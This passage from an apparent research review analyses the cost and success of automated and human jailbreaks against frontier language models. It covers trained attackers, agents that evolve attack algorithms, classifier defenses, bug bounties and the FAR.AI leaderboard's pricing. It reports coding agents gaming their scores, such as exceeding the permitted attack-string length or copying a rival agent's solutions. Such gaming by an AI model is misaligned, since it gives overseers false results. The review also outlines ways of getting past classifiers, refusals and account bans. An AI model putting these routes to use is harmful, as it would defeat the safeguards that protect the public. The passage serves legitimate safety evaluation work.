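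Attackers can also get more out of each attempt. In *TrailBlazer* (2026), the attacker bases its next choice on a record of its earlier choices. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), off-the-shelf open-weight models learned effective attacks on tool-using agents purely by interacting with those agents.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest trained attacker documented. Its training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. According to *GPT-Red*, the model found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5, and in settings outside its training. These results show that training can produce a strong general attacker, but most of them concern prompt injection, so they are weaker evidence about requests for forbidden help.

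### Agents that search for attack algorithms

A trained attacker writes better prompts within a procedure that people designed. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, changed the procedure itself. The agent started with a program that used nine known jailbreak techniques. In each five-minute cycle, it studied the last results, formed a hypothesis, edited the program and ran it against the targets. The system kept the edit if a combined score for success and variety rose, and undid it otherwise.

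The researchers tested whether rewriting the program helped by running three versions against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. Over the last 13 cycles, an agent that could change only numerical settings succeeded on 46% of attempts, one that could also add written techniques succeeded on 64%, and one that could change anything succeeded on 79%.

The middle version peaked at 83%, close to the unrestricted version's 85%, but its prompts became repetitive again within one or two cycles of each added technique, much as AutoDAN-Turbo had run out of strategies. The unrestricted agent lasted longer by combining techniques and choosing them to suit the request. However, the test ran for only thirty cycles, or two and a half hours, so the agent may not have reached its limit.

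The resulting prompts also worked on models not used in the search, where a set of 200 prompts had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than the best existing collection. A second set, developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, had success rates up to 16 percentage points higher than existing collections on leading models.

An agent that can rewrite its own attack will also exploit mistakes in the scoring. Gautam and colleagues first used judging criteria that were too lenient. On human-labeled examples, a third of the replies the judges flagged as harmful were not. With stricter criteria, that share fell to about 9%.

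In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had coding agents improve white-box algorithms that use a model's gradients to build attack strings. The agents started with the code and results of 33 published methods. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI safeguard classifier. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published method fooled the classifier on 19 of the 40, while the best algorithms from two separate runs fooled it on 30 and 32.

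The researchers chose the best version from each run by its score on those same 40 requests, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and a second experiment also showed one. Algorithms developed on three small models, with random text as the goal, made a much larger model output a chosen harmless word in all 50 tests, compared with 41 for the best existing method after automatic tuning. Meta had trained the larger model specifically to resist prompt injection.

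The agents mostly combined and adjusted published methods, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. When Opus 4.6 started with one method instead of 33, its lowest error was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full collection, even though it could still search the internet.

The agents could work unattended, but they did not reliably stay on task. People had to switch to a new target model when progress stalled, tell one agent to stop using a shortcut, and rewind another run after the agent had begun copying a competing agent's solutions. In one long run, Claude started gaming the score after about 95 versions, for example by exceeding the permitted length of the attack string. The reported error fell sharply, but the algorithm did no better on new requests.

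Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at this kind of search, so safeguards in Claude alone would not prevent it. The resulting algorithms still need the target model's gradients, which limits them mainly to open-weight models.

### Fixed cost and cost per use

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train attackers that learn once which prompts tend to produce a given behavior, instead of searching again for each request. They call these attackers "amortized", an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. They report a 100% success rate on part of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

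If *F* is the cost of learning, *n* the number of later successes and *v* the further cost of each one, the average cost per success is

*F*/*n* + *v*.

Zhou and colleagues put the cost of building AutoDAN-Turbo's library at about 60,000 model calls. Once the library exists, a successful attack takes 6.7 queries on average, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. For 100 jailbreaks, AutoDAN-Turbo would therefore need about 607 queries each, and PAIR would be far cheaper. For 1,000 jailbreaks the average falls to 67, and for 10,000 to 13. The two methods break even at

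60,000 / (52.6 − 6.7) ≈ 1,300 jailbreaks.

This figure is rough because the 60,000 includes calls to models other than the target, and the averages leave out failed attacks. Liu and colleagues' settings also allowed up to 300,000 attempts in the main learning stage, which would raise the break-even point to about 6,500.

AutoRedTeamer needed only 82 calls for set-up. On Llama 3.1 70B it used 14 calls per request, compared with 26 for PAIR, so it would make up for its set-up calls after seven requests. Set-up took so few calls largely because other people had already done the research. Anyone who obtains a finished library likewise avoids almost all of *F*.

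An attacker can also choose where to build the strategy library. The operator of a monitored service would probably notice 60,000 queries, but an attacker can build the library on their own copy of an open-weight model and then use it on the service. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban, as in the earlier examples, an account has about a 74% chance of surviving six failures and a 7% chance of surviving 52. Learning elsewhere could therefore make an attack much harder to catch, provided that the strategies transfer. Mia and colleagues list poor transfer to strongly aligned models as a common weakness of black-box attacks.

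Gautam and colleagues spent $116 and about 15 hours producing the 400 prompts in AutoRISE's two sets, or 29 cents per prompt. Reusing a prompt takes a single query. But the prompts are static, and a developer who obtains them can train a model to refuse them.

Patches change the calculation by limiting *n*. If an attacker builds the 60,000-call library expecting 1,000 jailbreaks, and a patch makes it useless after 200, the average rises from 67 queries per jailbreak to 307. A developer who patches quickly can thus make learned attacks take many more queries, even if the attacker can always learn again. The size of the increase depends on how much of the old library still works after a patch. The AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer tests didn't measure this because they used fixed versions of their targets.

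### When the defenses also learn

A few experiments do update the target during the attack. The most informative is *CHASE* (2026), in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for three rounds. The attacker's success rate, averaged over two sets of requests, rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the average rating for how convincing its successes were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. A combined score for how much harmful help the attacker obtained also fell, from 0.47 to 0.22.

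The defender also improved against attacks it had not trained on. Across five such attacks, the average harmfulness score of its replies fell from 0.27 after the first round to 0.12 after the third. The attacker could still get past each new version, but the replies it obtained were less harmful, and looking only at the success rate would have led to the opposite conclusion about the defender's progress.

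The balance between attacker and defender depends partly on how researchers set up the contest. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes giving the attacker extra training beforehand so that the defender would not dominate. This makes sense because the attacker learns little from groups in which every attack fails, and such groups become more common once the defender is far ahead.

An attacker that stores its old strategies could also benefit from retrying those that an earlier patch blocked, because a guardrail that trains only against the latest attacker can lose its resistance to earlier ones. For this reason, the system in *FORK* (2026), where attackers and guardrails each build up a library of skills, keeps every earlier version of both.

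*GPT-Red* has the largest experiment of this kind. OpenAI trained the attacker against a varied group of defenders that were also learning, and reports that the attacker kept adapting its strategies as they improved. This is the best evidence so far that an attacker can keep up with a changing target without a person supplying each new idea. But the attacker had two advantages that an outsider attacking a commercial service lacks. It could often see everything the defender did and the probability the defender assigned to each word, and one of the world's largest AI companies paid for its training.

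In all four projects, the defense that learned was the target model or its guardrail. A deployed product may also have separate classifiers and can ban accounts. *Claudini* shows that an agent can improve attacks on a classifier, but the researchers tested the classifier alone and had full access to its internals. To beat a complete system, the same input would also have to get a useful answer from the model behind the classifier. Beating all the layers at once can be much harder than beating one, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

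## Tests and records from deployed systems

Most of the laboratory attacks targeted models without classifiers or account bans. The few published tests of better-guarded commercial products had mixed results. In early 2025, thousands of hours of human effort produced one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers. A program later found another for $330, though that figure excludes most of what the attack required. Much less is known about how real criminals work.

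### From a bare model to a guarded product

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measures how well classifiers block jailbreaks. The company trained one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, using AI-written examples of permitted and forbidden material. It then sent 10,000 AI-written jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% when the classifiers were added. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance.

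The prompts were static, so 4.4% is not an upper limit for an attacker who adapts. But adapting is harder against a guarded product. A disguise that fools the classifier may confuse the model or make its answer worse. The attacker also learns less from each failure. A model's refusal often includes an explanation that an attacker model can try to rebut, whereas a classifier may reveal only that it blocked the message. If it blocks every version, a search program has no signal for which one came closest.

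Classifiers offer more protection when a task takes several steps. In an early test for GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used on a set of difficult biology tasks. If an attacker needs three such prompts, and each has an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, all three will get through about 0.03% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because whatever gets the first prompt through will probably work for the others.

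The target may also become stricter during the attack, as GPT-6 Astra does for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. In the formula for repeated attempts, *p* would then fall as the attacker's failed attempts accumulated. A test that sends thousands of prompts to a bare model does not measure this effect.

A model's own refusal rate is a poor guide to how well the whole product resists jailbreaks. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures seem to measure mainly the models' own refusals. But with all its safeguards on and after further fixes, Sol solved no benchmark tasks, even with the best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found.

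### The human baseline

Anthropic also invited people to attack its classifiers in two exercises. The first was a bug bounty with a prize of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so it might not have been practical as a product.

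The second was a public challenge in February 2025. An improved version of the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and participants had a week to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case, partly because that entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

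Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. In total, nearly 14,000 users tried, spending over 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. The universal jailbreak therefore took about 3,700 hours of collective effort, or over 10,000 if people who passed no questions are included.

One success is too few to establish a reliable rate. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random once every 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in *h* hours would be

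*e*^(−*h*/3,700).

At the rate of the 2025 public challenge, testers would find no universal jailbreak in the bug bounty's 3,000 hours 44% of the time. The prototype's perfect record is therefore weak evidence that it was stronger than the version in the challenge. CNAS (2026), a US think tank on national security, reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defensive method had gone through 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. At the challenge's rate, this would happen 63% of the time, so it is also weak evidence of improvement.

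The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness.

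A real attacker, however, may not need a universal jailbreak. Narrower successes were far more common, with all 339 participants getting past at least one question. The most successful strategies were mostly familiar manual ones, such as role play, encodings and replacing telltale words with harmless ones.

### An automated attack on the same kind of defense

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, announced that a program had beaten Anthropic's classifiers and one of OpenAI's. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, describes a black-box search that develops a reusable piece of text for getting harmful questions past a classifier. The search uses only whether the classifier blocked each input.

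*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from November 2025 on questions about biological misuse that the program had not used during its search.

| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Queries used in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
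| Price of the search | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with simple extra prompting | 68% | – |
| Best score with simple extra prompting | 80.4% | – |

Before the attack, the average score on each system was 0%. A score measures how well an answer did against a checklist of specific technical details, so an average of 25.5% does not mean that about a quarter of the questions were jailbroken. The averages leave out empty replies. If half of the attempts against Anthropic's system had returned nothing, for example, the average over all attempts would have been about 13%. The "best score" rows keep only the highest-scoring of many tries at each question, which favors the attacker, as the pooled rates in earlier experiments do.

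Readers also can't tell from the figures which company had the better defense, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while UK AISI wrote a separate set to match OpenAI's policies.

Even so, the result was an advance in automated attacks. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers, and that this one would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack on GPT-5's input classifier that had succeeded without human-written seeds. Many of the fuzzers described earlier depended on such seeds, but this program developed its own text for beating the classifier. Text it found by searching on only a few questions worked on many others.

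Davies and colleagues also tested the program on a basic classifier, which they built by prompting GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The program beat it in 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while each commercial system took more than 20 times as many. Random variation in the style of Best-of-N failed even against the basic classifier, so testing with a weak attack can make a classifier look much safer than it is.

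The search was also fast. Davies and colleagues date their tests of GPT-5 to November 6 and 7. If all 800,000 queries fell within those two days, the program sent at least 16,000 an hour. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge averaged about 80 chats an hour per person. At that rate, the program could send queries about 200 times as fast as one person, though it needed more of them than the participants did.

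### What the $330 leaves out

UK AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. At $100 an hour, three months of full-time work (about 500 hours) would cost $50,000 in labor alone, close to the $55,000 Anthropic paid the winners of its challenge. UK AISI has withheld its code, the successful text and some details of the method, so an outsider would have to repeat part of the work.

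This research is the fixed cost *F* in the formula for average cost. The few hundred dollars covers running a finished program against one more classifier, and each later question adds only a few queries. That price therefore matters most to someone who already has the program and plans to use it often.

The program beat only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that people had found. According to UK AISI, such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so this probably added little to the total cost. But the complete attack was not fully automated, and if a developer blocked that jailbreak, the program as tested could not replace it.

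The largest omission is account bans, because UK AISI developed and ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from enforcement. This kind of search triggers a huge number of flags, and UK AISI says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

The effect on cost could be large. Suppose that only one query in ten triggers a flag, and that each flag carries a 5% risk of a ban, the same risk as in the earlier examples. The search on Anthropic's system would then lose

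660,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3,300 accounts.

At a dollar each, the accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries. The attacker would also have to keep the company from linking thousands of accounts sending similar text. A well-funded group might still be able to run the search, but nobody could run it from one account for $330.

UK AISI notes that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers, who may have less time and smaller query budgets. Its result doesn't show that the classifiers failed to do this. Anthropic's human challenge also ran without normal enforcement, so neither test measured how well the complete system would resist a persistent attacker.

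UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and developed specific countermeasures. The published scores predate those changes, so they don't show whether the program could beat the updated classifiers. UK AISI expects that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because the program searches for new weaknesses instead of relying on a known one. If that is right, an attacker could respond to a patch by running another search, without having to think of a new idea for that part of the attack. Testing this would require running the same program again after each patch, under normal enforcement.

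### How long experts take

UK AISI has also recorded how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Davies gives further times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work. The Decoder reports a later test of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card summarizes the tests UK AISI ran on GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in July 2026.

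| System | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems | Biology | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| System released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| One unnamed model | Biology | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same unnamed model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | The Decoder |
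| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | Often within hours | OpenAI |

The time experts needed rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, but the two times measure different work. On the earlier system, the experts used an already public weakness, so the 10 minutes excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. On the later system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. The change still matters because a novice can copy a public attack in minutes but, according to UK AISI, would take far longer than an expert to develop a new one.

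Davies says that UK AISI's team also developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenses improved. The team might have taken longer to jailbreak the 2025 system with the attacks it had a year earlier. The record may therefore understate how much the defenses improved.

Seven hours is still less than one working day, and far less than the 3,700 hours spent on Anthropic's public challenge. But that total combines the work of hundreds of people, most of whom found no universal jailbreak. A company that estimated its risk from the crowd's average could badly underestimate a small, experienced team with its own tools.

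Defenses are also uneven within a single product. The unnamed model in Davies's talk took about 30 times as long to jailbreak for biology as for other harmful requests. A product can thus do very well in a company's published tests on biology while remaining easy to jailbreak on other subjects. Davies also found that some companies' recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours.

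### Capability and resistance

UK AISI used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents to compare how well each model resisted attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the relationship was weak. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097).

This seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. But their attackers were language models, many of them less capable than the targets. The people in the competition may have been able to exploit weaknesses in all the models, which would make the target's capability matter less. The measures also differ, since Panfilov and colleagues compared attacker-target pairs, while UK AISI averaged over a set of successful human attacks.

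UK AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into their safeguards. The weak correlation can't prove this, because something else might explain the remaining 90%. The comparison within one model is better evidence, because the model was equally capable whether the request was about biology or something else, yet it took far longer to jailbreak in the area where the company had concentrated its defenses.

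Making a model more capable can help an attacker. If the main model can use a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't, the monitor may be unable to read either side of a harmful conversation. A company that upgrades its main model may therefore need to upgrade the monitor too.

### The newest systems

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered requests they would otherwise refuse, and their answers were close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

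The results for OpenAI's models in 2026 fit this pattern. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify that the final version fixed the problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

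UK AISI, like OpenAI's other outside testers, had inside information about the safeguards, and it could read the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy. The hours in these rounds therefore don't predict how long an outsider would need. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them by launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. The full safeguards mostly stopped the best jailbreak from this search even before the fixes, and UK AISI seems to have found stronger ones. This shows that a very large automated search can miss attacks that a skilled team finds within hours, though UK AISI may have used automated tools as well. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*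 (2026) describes a smaller automated search that used public techniques and found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Fable 5 is the main exception to UK AISI's record. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic said after the launch that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak.

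This is stronger evidence than the clean results from Anthropic's earlier human tests, because the attackers included a team that had usually succeeded within a day. If experts needed seven hours on average and successes came at random, the chance of finding nothing in 100 hours would be less than one in a million. This calculation assumes that the experts worked at least 100 of the hours and had similar access to that in earlier tests. If both assumptions hold, Fable 5 was much harder for them to break than earlier systems.

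Many ordinary users have complained to Anthropic that the safeguards block too much. A company can make jailbreaks rarer by refusing more requests, so a fair comparison with other models would also need to measure how often each refuses legitimate requests. Fable 5's record also covers only universal jailbreaks. Narrower ones did appear, including the one that led the US government to impose export controls.

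### What is known of real attackers

The most consequential jailbreak dispute of 2026 concerned Fable 5. It involved researchers rather than criminals, and they did not use an automated search. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris's account of what they did. The researchers gave the model code with security flaws, some of which they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

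As a result, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, days after their public release. The government later lifted the controls.

There is little public evidence about people who attack these systems without permission, especially about whether they use programs or write their attacks by hand. Tests by UK AISI, participants in Anthropic's challenge and OpenAI's outside testers show what attackers could do, but the companies consented to all of them. The tests don't show how many people have tried the same thing without permission, or how many succeeded.

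The record of attacks on deployed systems is probably incomplete. A successful attacker has nothing to gain from publicizing a method, since the company would block it. Anyone who attacks an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. On a hosted service, the company can see the prompts but not necessarily how the user produced them. A program that sends thousands of variations an hour is easy to recognize, but one that finds a working prompt elsewhere can send only that prompt, which may look just like something a person wrote.

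Companies are most likely to notice attacks that trigger many flags, and an attack that gets past every safeguard on the first attempt may trigger none. The cases a company finds could therefore overrepresent clumsy programs and leave out both skilled people and programs that developed their attacks in private.

Companies also have reason to withhold what they do find. OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, for example, leaves out information that might help attackers. This makes sense for security, but it limits what outsiders can learn about the methods attackers use.

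Even the published cases have been hard to compare, because companies had no shared scale for rating them and two companies could describe the same event as a serious breach and a minor flaw. After the Fable 5 dispute, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale. The scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has now released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

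Real attackers may also have little need for the most advanced methods. Someone who wants help outside the best-defended areas may find a manual jailbreak in minutes, switch to a less protected product or remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Spending months on a program like UK AISI's makes sense mainly for someone who needs a leading model's help in biology or cybersecurity and can't get it more easily elsewhere. There are probably few such people, and those with the money and skill to build a program like this are also likely to be good at hiding it.

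## What it costs to find a jailbreak

Attackers gain more by switching products when companies protect them unevenly. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published prices for breaking four leading models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on the weakest model, while the same search found none on the two strongest. These prices are for one search method, and most other published prices measure something different, so they can't show whether jailbreaks are getting cheaper.

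### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some embed the harmful request in, for example, a story. Others add to the request, disguise it or follow up on the model's first reply. The researchers rewrote most of the techniques because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

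A program can combine these techniques into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the test had three rounds:

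1. Each combination faced eight requests in each domain. It advanced in any domain where it succeeded on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, and again had to succeed on half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 of the domain's requests. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Found by random search (1,000 tried) | Found with expert guidance (500 tried) | Average cost per find, random search |
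|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimate) |

A jailbreak counted even if it worked in only one domain. In the full results, neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. This contradicts FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

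Filters in front of the models may explain the biology result. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biology requests before the model could answer, and Grok's blocked about 80%. In the other domains, Gemini's blocked almost nothing and Grok's blocked at most 39%. Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains. But GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in chemistry and explosives, where its service blocked few requests in advance, so early blocking isn't the only defense that works.

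The judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. On 600 human-labelled replies, it marked 2.3% of failures as successes and 23.6% of successes as failures. By the formula for judge errors given earlier, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, just over the threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average 67% and usually fail the test.

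This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any success, which probably isn't true. On the older Grok 4.3, ten expert-guided combinations passed in biology. Still, the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. Missed successes are less likely to explain the results on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because human raters found no successes in a random sample of 200 replies from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

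### Random and expert-guided search

Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Someone choosing at random would therefore need to try about 16 combinations on Grok or 56 on Gemini to find a universal jailbreak, while someone with the expert's judgment would need one or two on Grok and about two on Gemini.

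The expert achieved this mostly by reusing a few techniques that tend to work and leaving out those that don't. Expert-guided attacks did best on the same models and domains as random attacks, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't reveal new ones. However, the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques, so the test couldn't show whether a person would invent a better one.

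A fuzzer could probably close much of this gap by favoring techniques that have worked before, as the better fuzzers do with their templates. The random search also relied on people, who had collected and rewritten the techniques.

### How the price is calculated

The $58 is an average. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on random search against Grok 4.5 and found 63 jailbreaks. But an attacker may need only one, and many of the 63 may be versions of the same idea. An appendix to the leaderboard report therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find the first jailbreak in a given domain.

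This imagined attacker tries combinations in random order. The attacker first tests each one on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 requests, and stops searching once a combination succeeds on at least 75% of them. By a standard statistical calculation, 103 is the smallest number of requests for which the test would accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% no more than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time.

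The estimated price is

*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*V*/*W*) × *D*,

where *c* is the price of one query, *s* the share of combinations that pass the first eight requests, *V* the number of combinations in the pool, *W* the number expected to pass both tests, and *D* a correction for duplicates.

Suppose an attacker has 200 combinations to try on the cooking assistant that must refuse dessert recipes, and each query costs 2 cents. If 10% of the combinations pass the first eight requests, testing a combination takes an average of

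8 + 95 × 0.1 = 17.5 queries,

which cost 35 cents. If five of the 200 combinations are universal jailbreaks, the attacker goes through about 40 before finding one, for a total of $14. Dividing the cost of testing the whole pool ($70) by the five finds gives the same result.

The duplicate correction then compares every pair of successful combinations. Their overlap is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose four of the five jailbreaks share six techniques and each adds one of its own. Any two of these four have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75. The fifth shares nothing with them. If all five are equally reliable, *D* is the sum of all the overlaps, including each jailbreak's overlap of 1 with itself, divided by the number of jailbreaks:

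*D* = (5 + 4 × 3 × 0.75) / 5 = 2.8.

The estimate rises from $14 to about $39. If all five were identical, *D* would be 5, and the price would be the same as if only one combination in the pool worked.

This correction is debatable, because an attacker who picks from the pool at random will still find a working jailbreak after about 40 tries, even if the five resemble one another. Duplicates matter more after a patch, since one fix might block four of the five. The corrected price therefore reflects how many separate weaknesses the model has more than it predicts what an attacker would spend.

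For Grok 4.5, the prices in the appendix range from $102 for chemistry to $206 for cyber, excluding biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they range from $307 to $581. The method used to calculate the price can reverse the order of the domains. Dividing spending by the number of jailbreaks found makes cyber Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the appendix it is the most expensive of the four domains with a known jailbreak. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates or have only just passed the threshold.

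Prices also depend on how efficiently the attacker tests. Without the quick check on eight requests, the median price across Grok's five domains rises from $164 to $925. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### A price when nothing works

When a search finds nothing, *W* is zero and the formula has no answer, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower limit by replacing *W* with 3. If 3 in every *V* possible combinations worked, *V* combinations chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of all failing. After *V* failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every *V* combinations work.

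In the cooking example, suppose that 10% of the 200 combinations again pass the first check but none passes the second. The attacker would need at least 200/3, or about 67, combinations on average, costing about $23. If the tester tried 400 combinations without success, this lower limit would double to about $47 because the tester would know more about the assistant, even though the assistant would be no safer.

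The limit applies to the average attacker, and many would spend less. If the true share of working combinations were exactly at the limit, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending the average amount.

The figure is $14,200 for every combination of model and domain where no jailbreak was found, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap in price compares the average cost of the jailbreaks that were found with a lower limit set largely by the size of the test. The real gap could be much larger.

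The limit also holds only for this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, described the test as deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Other tests suggest that this omission matters. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, but before the model's launch, UK AISI's experts had found one in six hours. They also found several universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixes may explain part of the difference. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said outside testers had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but that UK AISI could not check this itself.

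Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single messages with attacks over several turns on 15 models. It shows that a model that does very well against single messages can be several times easier to break in a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. It fell for some models, including three from Amazon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a December 2026 tracker from the security company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

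FAR.AI plans to add new models to the leaderboard as they come out, but the July results predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They may also be out of date for Grok. The security vendor F5 uses a different test, and its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks the later Grok 4.7 third, ahead of several Claude and GPT models.

### Prices from different studies

The table compares the main published prices for automated attacks. Query counts for the FAR.AI search are minimums because they include only the first round of testing, which used 40,000 queries per model.

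| Study and date | Target | What counts as a success | Price per success | Queries per success | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
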